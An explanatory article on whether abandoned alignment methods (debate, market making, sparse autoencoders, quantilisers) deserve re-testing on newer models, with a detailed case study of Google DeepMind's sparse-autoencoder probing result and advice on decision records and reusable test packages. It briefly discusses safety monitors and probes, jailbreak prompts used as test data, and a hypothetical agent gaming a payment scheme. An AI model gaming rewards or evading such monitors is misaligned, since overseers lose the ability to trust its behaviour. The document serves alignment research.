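# Re-testing Abandoned AI Alignment Methods as Models Improve

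## Why a failed alignment method may deserve another test

An alignment method is a technique for making an AI system behave as its developers or users intend, or for revealing when it does not. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a language model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers like those they rated highly. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a postdoctoral researcher's map of the field, puts RLHF under value learning and lists scalable oversight separately. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes scalable oversight as the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. One proposal is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues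 for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it.

Researchers may abandon a method that no one has refuted, and outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a method was refuted or just dropped. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the field into roughly 70 research agendas. Its *Methodology* page describes a "Graveyard" for inactive agendas, separate from agendas that published nothing that year, but neither label means that the idea was found to be bad.

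When researchers conclude that a method failed, they are relying on tests of particular models at a particular time, and the choice of model can decide the result. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, is not itself an alignment method, but it illustrates the problem because it is easy to try on many models. *LongSocialBench* (2026) tested it on 18 models that answered questions about long online discussions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 9.9 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 8.3, but several others gained little or got worse, and the average gain was 2.4. A team with access to only one of those models could have concluded that the technique helps a lot, makes little difference or does harm, depending on the model. Results for debate also vary by model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*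 (2026), debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge and seems to have lowered that of another.

Results also depend on the prompt, the instructions the model receives. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning at several levels of difficulty. At one level, a request to reason first raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. At another level, most of the open-weight models lost 14 to 27 points, which the paper attributes to the reasoning text leaving too little room for the answer to come out in the required machine-readable format. A reader who saw only the scores would have concluded that the models could not do the task. The paper concludes that each gain or loss is specific to a combination of model and prompt template. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured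 a gain from debate of 14.0 points under one prompt and 7.3 under a simpler one, with the same models and task.

A verdict on a method also depends on the baseline, the simpler or standard alternative it must beat to be worth using. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes earlier experiments that compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues to the judge. Consultancy did badly, but the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Some of debate's apparent advantage may therefore have come from the judge being gullible in the consultancy condition.

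### Method gain and its three patterns

Write B(c) for the baseline's score on a model of capability c, and M(c) for the score with the method on the same model. The method gain is then

G(c) = M(c) − B(c).

A researcher measures only one or two points on this curve with the models available at the time. The table below shows scores for three invented methods on four invented models. Each cell gives the baseline score, the score with the method, and the gain in brackets, all out of 100.

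| Invented method | Model A (weakest) | Model B | Model C | Model D (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 50 → 50 (0) | 56 → 55 (−1) | 62 → 68 (+6) | 68 → 77 (+9) |
| Method 2 | 55 → 67 (+12) | 68 → 77 (+9) | 82 → 86 (+4) | 94 → 94 (0) |
| Method 3 | 60 → 65 (+5) | 72 → 75 (+3) | 84 → 83 (−1) | 93 → 88 (−5) |

Method 1 has a capability floor, a level of ability below which it gives no gain, somewhere between models B and C. A team that had only A and B would reasonably shelve the method based on its results.

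The gain from Method 2 falls to zero on model D. The score with the method rises at every step, from 67 to 94, but the baseline rises faster, and G grows only where M rises faster than B. Because no score can exceed 100, G(c) cannot exceed 100 − B(c). On model D that limit is 6 points, so the zero might mean that the method has become useless or that the test has become too easy to show a difference.

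Method 3 helps weak models and harms strong ones. Anyone who adopted it based on its results with model A and never retested it would be losing 5 points by model D.

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest real example of a method that works only above a certain model size. The researchers tested models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), by adding a request to avoid stereotypes to each question. The request began to work at 22 billion parameters on a standard set of questions about social bias. At 175 billion, combining the request with a prompt to think the question through before answering cut the bias score by 84%. An earlier group had tried similar instructions on a model with 345 million parameters and found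 no reduction in bias. Ganguli and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to size and RLHF training, but the two groups also used different question sets, so the comparison does not settle the cause. The method also did not help on every test. On one about law school admissions, the largest model went from a 3% gap against Black applicants to a 7% gap in their favour, which is worse if the aim is a small gap.

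The minimum model size at which a method works is not fixed. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) reports moral self-correction in smaller models than earlier work had suggested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about chain-of-thought prompting, which works only above a certain model size that keeps shrinking as developers train models for that style of reasoning. Parameter count is therefore a poor choice for c, and a score on a fixed set of tasks, with no method applied, is a better one.

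For methods that involve two models, the formula must include the capabilities of both. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) studied a technique in which a weaker model supplies the training signal for a stronger one. The improvement was larger when the strong model was larger, and smaller when the gap between the two models was wider. If only the strong model improves from one year to the next, these effects oppose each other, so it is not obvious in advance whether the improvement will grow or shrink.

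In a small direct test, a prompt that helped two weaker models hurt a stronger one. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, wrote a strict prompt that forbade the model to use outside knowledge or common sense, and compared it with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on school mathematics problems. On GPT-4o mini, the strict prompt scored 93% and chain-of-thought scored 91%. On GPT-4o, the scores were 97% and 93%. On GPT-5, the strict prompt scored lower, with 94.00% against 96.36%. Khan argues that the rules that kept the mid-level model from inventing complications made GPT-5 read the problems too literally.

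The evidence for the positive half of that result is weak. Each model was run once on 100 problems, and the GPT-4o lead is only four problems, which could be chance (p = 0.125 on a simple sign test). The evidence for the negative half is stronger because it uses 1,317 problems. However, Khan identifies the model as a preview version dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is somewhat unclear which model he tested. The work also concerns mathematics, not alignment, and although it shows that a reversal is possible, it doesn't measure how common reversals are.

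### Five reasons for dropping an idea

Whether a better model could change a verdict depends on why researchers gave the idea up.

Some methods failed because the models were too weak. These are the most promising to test again because models have since become more capable, but it matters which ability was missing. A method that failed because models could not follow a two-line instruction will probably do better now. Making models better at arguing does not help a method that failed because the human judges could not follow the argument.

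Some alignment methods were abandoned because a baseline that used fewer resources did better. Better models raise both scores, so the comparison can shift in favor of either one, and the old gain is a poor guide to the new one. In *leogao's shortform*, a series of short forum posts on research practice, leogao claims that most techniques look good only until someone picks a strong enough baseline. If that is right, a re-test against the old baseline is worth little. The better baseline may also be one part of the method itself. Elasky and colleagues found that a single independent critique recovers most of the benefit of a full debate with fewer resources.

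Better models do not refute a valid argument that a method fails in principle, and good results on present models do not disprove a prediction about future ones. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* examines a common safeguard, the KL penalty, which penalises a model for drifting too far from the behaviour of a trusted starting model, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It argues that when the starting model is a pure predictor of trusted behaviour, the penalty stops being reliable for an advanced agent, so better models would make the method worse. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes a similar argument about RLHF. It says that RLHF works pretty well on current models but predicts that it will fail on superhuman ones, because human raters cannot reliably check their work.

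Changing an assumption can make such an argument no longer apply. *AI safety via market making* grew out of an older proposal to get true information from a liar by paying the liar whenever a statement changes the listener's mind. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, concluded that the scheme was untenable because a liar who plans ahead would split the information into arbitrarily small pieces and collect a payment for each. The newer proposal keeps the payment rule but requires a myopic agent, one that maximizes only its next reward. Christiano's objection doesn't apply to such an agent, but someone has to build one, and whether better models make that easier or harder is an open question.

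The fourth reason is that a method may now cost less to run. Suppose a method needs 40 model calls to check one answer. At 5 cents a call, each check costs $2. If the price falls to half a cent a call, each check costs 20 cents, and the method may become worth using even if its benefit is unchanged. This saving depends on the price of the model used, and the most capable model is rarely the cheapest. If the cost was human labour, cheaper computation does not help unless a model can do the human's part, and a test with a model in that role is not quite the same test.

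Finally, researchers and funders may leave a method because its founder changes jobs or a neighbouring approach looks more tractable. The *Shallow Review* describes one current approach to interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) that applies lightweight tools to concrete problems and does not pursue complete reverse-engineering. A shift to an approach like this can leave an older programme without researchers even though no test has gone against it. Better models may make a first proper test possible. In practice the reasons for abandoning a method overlap, because disappointing results on weak models tend to drive away the people who would have run the next test.

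### Ideas that researchers describe as abandoned

In 2026 a participant in an online alignment forum asked which alignment ideas the field had approximately abandoned, and offered a list that others extended. The main entries were these:

- Impact measures: penalties on an AI system for changing its surroundings more than its task requires.
- Quantilisers: systems that choose at random among, say, the best 10% of the actions a trusted source might take, and so avoid the extreme action that scores highest.
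- Assistance games, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL): a setting in which human and machine share a goal that only the human knows, so the machine has to infer it from what the human does.
- Microscope AI: a plan to train a powerful model, never let it act, and study its internals for knowledge that people can then use themselves.
- Factored cognition: the splitting of a hard question into small ones that separate workers, human or AI, can answer without seeing the whole.

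The list also included market making and STEM AI, a proposal to confine AI systems to science and engineering so that they learn little about people.

One participant asked whether "abandoned" meant correctly abandoned or only that people seemed to have stopped. The person who had started the thread meant the latter. The distinction matters when choosing what to test again. The claim that a method was correctly abandoned needs a result or an argument to support it, but researchers can stop working on a method for the fifth reason alone.

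Several participants denied even the weaker claim. One said that market making was no more abandoned than debate or amplification, since the field has trouble getting any sophisticated oversight technique to work. Two defended Microscope AI, and one of them expected most people to turn to it once a training run looked seriously dangerous. Another argued that developers already practise a version of quantilisation by accident, because they use the KL penalty to stop a model's output from degenerating. One participant agreed that the field had largely dropped assistance games, but thought the idea was basically right and just hard to make robust when designers misspecify the problem.

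These opinions come from a handful of people, and no count of papers or researchers supports them. They are useful as a list of candidates for re-testing, but they are not evidence that any of the methods would pass or fail now.

### Re-runs, replications and new research

A re-run applies the same test of the same method to a newer model to see whether the original conclusion still holds. It differs from a replication, which also keeps the original model and checks whether the conclusion was sound, and from new research on an old theme, which changes the method or the test. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), for example, builds a market-making system in which several language models trade on the probability that a claim is true. A good result there would be encouraging for market making in general, but it could not show that an earlier version had failed only because it lacked a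 better model. Khan's comparison is close to a true re-run because it uses the same prompts and the same source of problems on successive models. The comparison between Ganguli and colleagues' results and the earlier bias experiment is not, because the questions and the training changed along with the model size.

Re-testing a method on a newer model without repeating the test on the old one leaves open the possibility that the first result was a mistake. leogao puts the chance that a surprising result in one's own experiment is a bug at 80% until proven otherwise. An early version of Khan's scoring code took the last number in each answer as the result and misread about 15% of the answers; he caught the error in a trial on ten problems. If a similar error had led researchers to abandon a method years ago, a re-run with corrected code would show an improvement that was not due to the newer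 model, and only a second run on the old model would reveal this.

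## Recording why an idea was dropped

When a dropped method works in a later test, the later team needs to know what the earlier team did to tell whether the success came from a better model or a corrected bug. A decision record is a document that states what a team dropped, the evidence for dropping it, and what would change the decision. It can be much shorter than a paper because its reader only wants to know whether a second test is worth the money.

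Seven fields cover most of what someone needs when deciding whether to re-test a dropped idea: the claim tested, the exact models, the baseline, the effort put into making the method work, how far it fell short (with the uncertainty), the reason for dropping it, and an observable condition for re-testing it.

### What each field saves a later tester

The record has to state the claim that was tested, specifically enough that a test could show it to be false, such as "Debate raises this judge's accuracy on these questions by at least 5 points over consultancy." "Debate does not work" is too vague for a later team to test. If the record omits the original claim, the later team has to choose its own version, and a success could mean either that the verdict has changed or only that the new claim was easier to meet.

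The record should include the exact model version, the settings and the prompts. The doubtful version date in Khan's GPT-5 test makes his most interesting comparison hard to repeat. Companies also withdraw older models, so it helps to note whether the weights are public.

The baseline field should hold the baseline's own score as well as the gain over it. A gain of 5 points could mean 65 against 60 or 99 against 94, and in the second case scores have almost no room left to improve. A record of only debate's early lead over consultancy would have left out how readily the judge believed the consultant.

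Teams often don't record how much effort they put into a method before dropping it. Testing one prompt for an afternoon and testing forty variants over three months can produce the same score, but the three months of testing are much stronger evidence against the method. Listing the variants also saves money. If each costs $150 to run, a successor without the list may spend $6,000 repeating all forty.

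The recorded shortfall needs an error range. Suppose the baseline answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the method answers 66. Treating the two scores as independent, the 95% interval on that 4-point shortfall is about ±13 points, so the method might actually be better than the baseline. With the same percentages on 2,000 questions, the interval is about ±3 points, and the shortfall is probably real. If the record gives only "4 points worse" and a re-run on a newer model puts the method 3 points ahead, nobody can tell whether anything has changed without running the old model again, which roughly doubles the cost.

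A later team that knows why an idea was dropped can tell whether to watch for progress in capability, prices or baselines.

The condition for re-testing an idea has to be one that someone outside the project can check, such as "when an open-weight model answers 80% of this fixed question set without help." Checking this takes an afternoon and requires no knowledge of the project. "When models are better" is not a useful condition because it comes true every few months. Without a checkable condition, the timing of the next test depends on who happens to remember the idea.

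### Google DeepMind's decision on sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give less priority to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), then one of the most popular tools for studying the internals of language models. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in a post detailed enough to serve as a decision record.

When a language model processes text, each layer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list rarely corresponds to one idea. An SAE is a separate network that converts the list x into a longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from z. In one common version, training minimises

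‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises a bad rebuild, the second penalises non-zero entries in z, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z is called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept that a person can name. Anthropic, for instance, found one for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that worked the bridge into its answers.

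A linear probe is much simpler. Researchers label examples as, say, harmful or harmless, and training finds weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is high for the harmful ones. The team calls this probe dense because it uses every number in x. A sparse SAE probe is trained for the same task but uses only a few latents from z.

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals later, they should already help with something. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They thought a probe built on a few meaningful latents would be less likely than a dense probe to pick up coincidences in the training data, so it should do better on prompts unlike those in that data.

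They ran the test on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, and read the activations at layer 20. The training set had 4,046 prompts, made up of harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless, ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The hard test had 3,850 prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's refusals) that the team had kept out of training. It also included harmless prompts that could be mistaken for harmful ones, such as a request to repeat a harmful-looking text in capital letters.

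The team scored the dense probe by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It scored 1.0 on the training data, 1.0 on similar new prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single latent did much worse and could not even fit the training data. Probes with around 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team suspected that its SAEs' training data had included too little chat, so it fine-tuned them on conversations, but this closed only about half of the gap.

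The test's design limits what its result shows in two ways. First, the dense probe scored so well that no rival could have beaten it by more than about 0.001. The team had said that it would count a near miss as a success, so the test was fair by that standard, but it could hardly have shown SAEs winning. Second, the dense probe benefited from SAEs' help in finding a flaw in the data. While inspecting latents, the team noticed one that responded to question marks, and realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. It cleaned up such differences before training any probe, although it thought that it could have found these flaws in other ways.

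The team called its probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a change of course. Other groups had reached similar conclusions at about the same time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAE probes under scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifted test data. SAEs sometimes won on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. The choice of baseline also affected the results. Pooling SAE latents over a whole text raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% against a stronger baseline that could also use the whole text.

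Work on steering (pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept) and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) also produced negative results. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. The one exception was an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse, in which SAEs had a slight advantage.

### The post as a decision record

The table fills in the seven fields from the post.

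| Field | What the post supplies | What a later tester would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Sparse SAE probes should match or come close to dense probes on unfamiliar harmful prompts | A number for "close" |
| Models | Gemma 2 9B, chat version, layer 20; the public Gemma Scope SAEs and fine-tuned versions | Little |
| Baseline | Dense linear probe, with AUROC of 1.0, 1.0 and about 0.999 | A test with more headroom |
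| Effort | Retraining and fine-tuning on chat, several variants of fine-tuning, two ways of choosing latents | Researcher time and computing cost |
| Shortfall | "Much worse" for one latent; about half the gap closed by fine-tuning | The sparse probes' scores in figures, with error ranges |
| Reason | A cheap baseline won, and other studies agreed | Why the SAE probes lost |
| Condition | An important and tractable new direction, or significant progress on core problems | A threshold that someone could check |

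The size of the shortfall is the most awkward omission, because the post gives the scores for single latents only in plots, and its written descriptions do not quite agree. The summary calls these probes much worse than the dense one, but the results section reports that the best single latent from a fine-tuned SAE came close in some cases. The post does give figures for a related test of a linear probe trained on the rebuilt list x̂. On unfamiliar prompts, that probe scored 0.048 below the one trained on x, and 0.039 below it after the SAE was fine-tuned, presumably in AUROC. On prompts similar to the training data, the loss before fine-tuning was only 0.0018, so the SAE discarded something that mattered mainly on unfamiliar data. Fine-tuning recovered about a fifth of the loss on unfamiliar prompts, whereas the summary gives the recovery for sparse probes as half. Anyone testing whether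 a 2026 SAE had improved would first have to decide which of these gaps to measure.

Another source partly fills in the effort field. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Neel Nanda, the team's lead, says that the team spent most of 2024 on SAEs and that he learned little in the first half of that year. That time covers the whole SAE programme, though, and the harmful-intent test was only one part of it.

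The team was candid about the reason. It listed four possible explanations for the failure:

- Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail.
- The SAEs might have learned the right concepts badly.
- They might have missed some of the concepts altogether.
- Their latents might represent misleading patterns just as well as meaningful ones.

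The team guessed that several of these were true at once. Better training could fix the second and third, but the first might be a fundamental limit. None of the four is that Gemma 2 9B was too weak, so having a more capable model is not by itself a reason to rerun the test. A stronger model could still matter indirectly, if it happened to represent harmful intent as a single clean concept.

The team's condition was "significant progress", and it named some of the problems it had in mind, such as latents that fail to respond to examples they should cover. It also mentioned a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, as a hopeful sign. But two people could disagree about whether significant progress had happened. A stricter condition might be to test again when a probe on at most 20 latents comes within 0.01 AUROC of a dense probe, on a public set of unfamiliar prompts where the dense probe scores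 below 0.95. These numbers are only illustrative, but anyone could check a new result against them.

Part of the hard test came from an internal chat dataset, so outsiders could later build a similar test but could not repeat the original exactly.

### What had happened to the verdict by 2026

The baseline, linear probes, did well. In 2025 Smith and colleagues expected that such probes could monitor frontier models for unsafe behaviour using little compute. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes production safeguards that do this, including a later version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which combines separate classifiers with linear probes. According to the paper, these small monitors are appealing because developers can retrain them with little compute and add them to a base model that keeps changing.

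SAEs improved too, but not enough to overturn the 2025 verdict on probing. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites the Google DeepMind result and proposes a different way of training SAEs. On Pythia-160M, a very small model, the method raised sparse probing scores by about 2 points. It also substantially improved performance on unfamiliar data, but probes trained on the raw activations still did better. Of the newer results, this is the closest to a re-run. The original condition, "significant progress", is too vague to determine whether this result meets it, whereas the stricter condition above would have given a yes or a no.

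*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) addresses the question that the team had found hardest, whether the flaws are fundamental or fixable. It tests whether SAEs fail on unfamiliar data because sparse methods cannot succeed there or because particular parts of the SAE are at fault. To separate these explanations, it replaces parts of the SAE. Some of its methods keep the dictionary that an SAE has learned (the list of directions its latents stand for) but compute the latents afresh for each input, and others use the correct dictionary from the start. The hard test contains combinations of latents that never occurred together in training. According to the paper's subtitle, linear probes also fail at this kind of generalisation. If they fail in the same way on practical tasks, the baseline has a weakness that the harmful-intent test did not expose, and a future comparison ought to include such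 cases.

The evidence on steering became more mixed. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on a Stanford website, mentions a reply to the negative steering study. According to the reply's title, SAEs can outperform simple baselines after all.

#### Checks against random baselines

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) challenged the scores that researchers had used to show that SAEs work. They began with artificial data, built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, so they could check whether an SAE had found the right ones. In the more realistic of their two settings, four SAE designs each captured 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%.

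They then trained SAEs on real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with versions in which they had fixed some of the parts at random. One version let each latent's direction move only slightly from its random starting point. It came close to the ordinary SAE on every measure:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, as scored by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
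| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing of facts in the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

But "slightly" understates how far the directions could move. The rule allowed a cosine similarity as low as 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees, which leaves room to learn something. When the directions could not move at all, reconstruction fell to 0.58, and the editing score also dropped well below that of the ordinary SAE. The result supports the paper's interpretation that the usual scores cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful concepts. Korznikov and colleagues say explicitly that they are criticizing the metrics, not passing a verdict on SAEs.

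The 2025 post partly anticipated this. It said that nobody can check an SAE against the true concepts inside a model because nobody knows what they are, which was one reason for running a practical test. But it also assumed that SAEs show far more structure than chance would produce. The random baselines make the standard scores weaker evidence for that assumption. They do not affect the harmful-intent result, because they compare SAEs only with other SAEs, not with dense probes.

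#### A different job for the same tool

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, that the negative results all come from tasks in which the researcher names a concept in advance and uses the SAE to detect it, steer with it or remove it. The good results come from tasks in which the researcher does not know the concept beforehand.

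One of their examples uses a large set of news headlines with data on how many readers clicked. The researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, pick out the latents that predict clicks, and have a language model describe each one. The descriptions become hypotheses, such as that headlines about a certain theme draw more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, which included prompting a language model for ideas, and human raters found them more helpful. An unreliable latent does less damage here than in a monitor, because researchers can check the resulting hypothesis without the SAE by labeling the headlines directly.

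Peng and colleagues also offer a simple explanation for why SAEs lose at detection. The rebuilt list x̂ holds less information than x, so a probe that uses it starts at a disadvantage. Better models and better SAEs would not remove that disadvantage, but they might still reverse the verdict, because discarding information can help when the discarded part is misleading, which is what the Google DeepMind team had hoped for.

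A reader of the original record could have predicted this turn fairly well. The post listed hypothesis generation and model auditing among the "signs of life", and it recommended SAEs for exploring mysterious failures. The position paper adds a clearer distinction and more cases. It strengthens the case for SAEs for an auditor who does not know what to look for, but not for a developer who needs to monitor known dangers. Even for the auditor, the advantage of SAEs is uncertain, since Kantamneni and colleagues could use simple baselines to match them at finding flaws in datasets.

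Google DeepMind's behaviour fits this reading. In December 2025 it released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of interpretability tools for the Gemma 3 models. Its post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs for every layer of every model up to 27 billion parameters, including versions fine-tuned for chat, but repeats that fundamental research on SAEs remains a low priority. With these SAEs available, a re-run on newer models takes much less compute, because the tester no longer has to train them. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a high-end processor to train each of theirs.

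The 2025 post predicted well where SAEs would and would not be useful, but it was less helpful for deciding when to revisit them.

### Why negative results stay unpublished

According to a 2023 survey of alignment research agendas, the field has almost no common knowledge of what people have abandoned and why. It also found that the active agendas had changed completely in five years. The "Graveyard" in the *Shallow Review* is a partial remedy, but listing an idea there does not explain why people dropped it.

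Cost is part of the explanation. The Alignment Journal, a new venue for alignment research, estimates that a typical research paper in the United States costs between $50,000 and $200,000 to produce, including salaries. A team that has given up on an idea has little reason to spend the last part of that sum finishing the paper when it could start a new project. Negative results are also harder to make convincing, because readers can always suspect that the team gave up too early or made a mistake. A negative result therefore needs more checks than a positive result of the same size, yet brings the team less credit.

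Existing venues do not help much. According to the journal, machine learning conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities, and traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with alignment. Machine learning has workshops on negative results, such as the series *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, but the journal's criticisms of workshops in general would apply to them too: they are expensive to attend, filter poorly for quality, and do not give authors a formal publication for their careers.

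That leaves informal outlets. One is the team progress update, such as the Google DeepMind post, which presents findings that the team did not think suited a paper. Individuals sometimes write up their failures too. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025) describes several failed independent projects from a sabbatical, but only those that "still have something to say". The omitted projects may be the sort that somebody else will try again.

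The Alignment Journal has said that negative results are in scope and that it would like more of them. In autumn 2026 it was taking papers by invitation and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It will probably not become a regular venue for decision records, though, because it asks for claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark were deleted. It also expects to reject interpretability findings that come without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. "SAE probes lost to linear probes on Gemma 2 9B" meets neither requirement. A refutation of a published result might get in, and so might a general argument about why sparse probes lose. The organisers have also said that they do not yet plan to take replications of empirical work. These choices are reasonable for a journal about foundations, but they mean that ordinary failed experiments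 will remain in blog posts and private notes.

### Whether records are worth the time

The obvious objection is that records take time to write and that hardly anyone will read them. A rough calculation helps. If a record takes h hours to write, would save a later team s hours, and has a probability p of finding such a reader, it pays for itself when

p × s > h.

If writing takes 6 hours and saves 120 hours, p has to exceed 5%. For a project that lasted a week and would take a week to repeat, s is about 40 hours and p has to exceed 15%, which is high for a minor failure.

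The evidence on p is thin. The position paper, the random-baseline checks and the work on masked training all cite the Google DeepMind post, so people did read it. But it came from a prominent team and concerned a fashionable method. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and to the number of young researchers he was mentoring. A failed side project by an unknown researcher will not get the same attention. The citations also show only that others used the post as background, which doesn't require a full record.

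Records can also do harm, because busy readers remember the verdict but not its qualifications. Smith and colleagues wrote that they did not consider SAEs useless or think everyone should stop working on them. Peng and colleagues nevertheless cite that team's decision as an example of the pessimism about SAEs that followed the negative results. Recording a specific condition for revisiting the method gives some protection against this misreading, because readers can then see that the decision is provisional and what would reverse it.

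The objection holds for small projects but is weak for large ones. After a week's work, three lines in a shared file are enough: what the team tried, what outperformed it, and why the team stopped. After months of work, six more hours is a small addition, and the team will have most of the material at hand if it writes the record before people move on. If time is short, the fields to write first are effort, reason and condition. A successor can often recover model versions and scores from old logs, but usually can't recover the forty unsaved variants or the team's view of what went wrong once its members have left.

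## Building a test that runs on later models

With a decision record, a later team knows what to test and when, but it still needs a way to run the test, and rebuilding an experiment from a published paper is slow. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of running Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for language models. Volunteers who convert a published test for the collection follow a five-week schedule, then check whether a leading model scores within 5% of the original result. Fairly often the score falls outside that range because the original authors left out details such as the exact model version or the temperature (a setting for how random the model's word choices are).

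A test package avoids most of this work. It contains the code, data, baselines and reference results needed to rerun a test.

### What goes into a package

The code should send text to the model and receive text back through an interface that doesn't depend on any one developer, with the model's name as a setting. Inspect, an open-source toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), works this way. AISI says it supports more than 20 model providers as well as models on the user's own machine, so moving a test to a new model can mean changing one word in a command. A test is also easier to move if it needs only text from the model. EleutherAI's evaluation harness, another widely used toolkit, scores many multiple-choice tasks by comparing the probabilities a model gives to each answer, which many commercial services don't disclose.

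The tasks stay fixed across models. Each needs an identifier and a verified label, with a note on how the label was verified. The baseline's code belongs in the same package, so that the method and the baseline get the same model, questions and compute limit. The limit matters because raising it for an AI agent changes both the agent's measured capability and how fast frontier AI appears to improve, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

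Raw outputs (every prompt, reply and verdict) let a later team re-score an experiment without paying for new model calls. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, scored judges by macro-F1, which averages one score for recognising right solutions and another for recognising wrong ones. The researchers chose it because one judge always agreed with its consultant, which gave an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. A reader objected that macro-F1 also favours a judge who guesses evenly over one who guesses "right" most of the time. The researchers then recalculated their results with Youden's J, which is zero for any guesser. It is the share of right solutions accepted plus the share of wrong ones rejected, minus 1. Debate kept its lead in all five combinations of models and tasks where they had reported one.

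Re-analysing old data can also change how people interpret a result. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-analysed a 2022 experiment in which people who could question a language model did better than people alone or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy helps less once models know most of what their overseers know.

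Results for individual questions are worth keeping for statistical reasons too. Suppose a judge gets 350 of 500 questions right with the baseline and 375 with the method, a gain of 5 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval from −0.5 to 10.5, so the gain could be chance. Abbas and colleagues recommend a paired analysis, which takes the difference d on each question and computes

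mean(d) ± 1.96 × SD(d)/√N,

where SD(d) is the standard deviation of the differences and N is the number of questions. If the two conditions disagreed on only 45 questions, with the method right on 35 of them and the baseline on 10, the interval narrows to 2.4–7.6. Nobody can do this calculation from the two totals alone.

The package also needs a reference model, an open-weight model that the team stores unchanged. A later tester runs this model before testing the new one. If its score differs from its original score by more than chance would explain, something in the package has changed.

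Finally, one command should run everything and report the resources used. For example, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) runs eight measures for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from a single script and was designed to return results within one to two hours for each SAE.

### One package from input to output

Suppose a team has shelved a form of debate in which one model solves a programming problem, a second model assesses the solution, and a weaker judge decides whether it works. Elasky and colleagues used a similar arrangement. With invented quantities, a package for it could run like this:

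1. The user names a proposer, a critic and a judge in a settings file and sets a spending limit.
2. The package runs the reference models on 50 of its 500 problems and stops if the result differs from the stored one by more than chance allows.
3. The proposer writes a solution to each problem. The package runs hidden tests on the solution and labels it right or wrong.
4. The judge rules on each solution three times, in separate conversations: with the solution alone, with the proposer's explanation added (consultancy), and with the critic's assessment added (debate).
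5. The package compares the verdicts with the labels and calculates debate's gain over each baseline, with an interval.
6. It saves every output and prints the gains, the versions of all models and software, the number of replies it could not read, and the bill.

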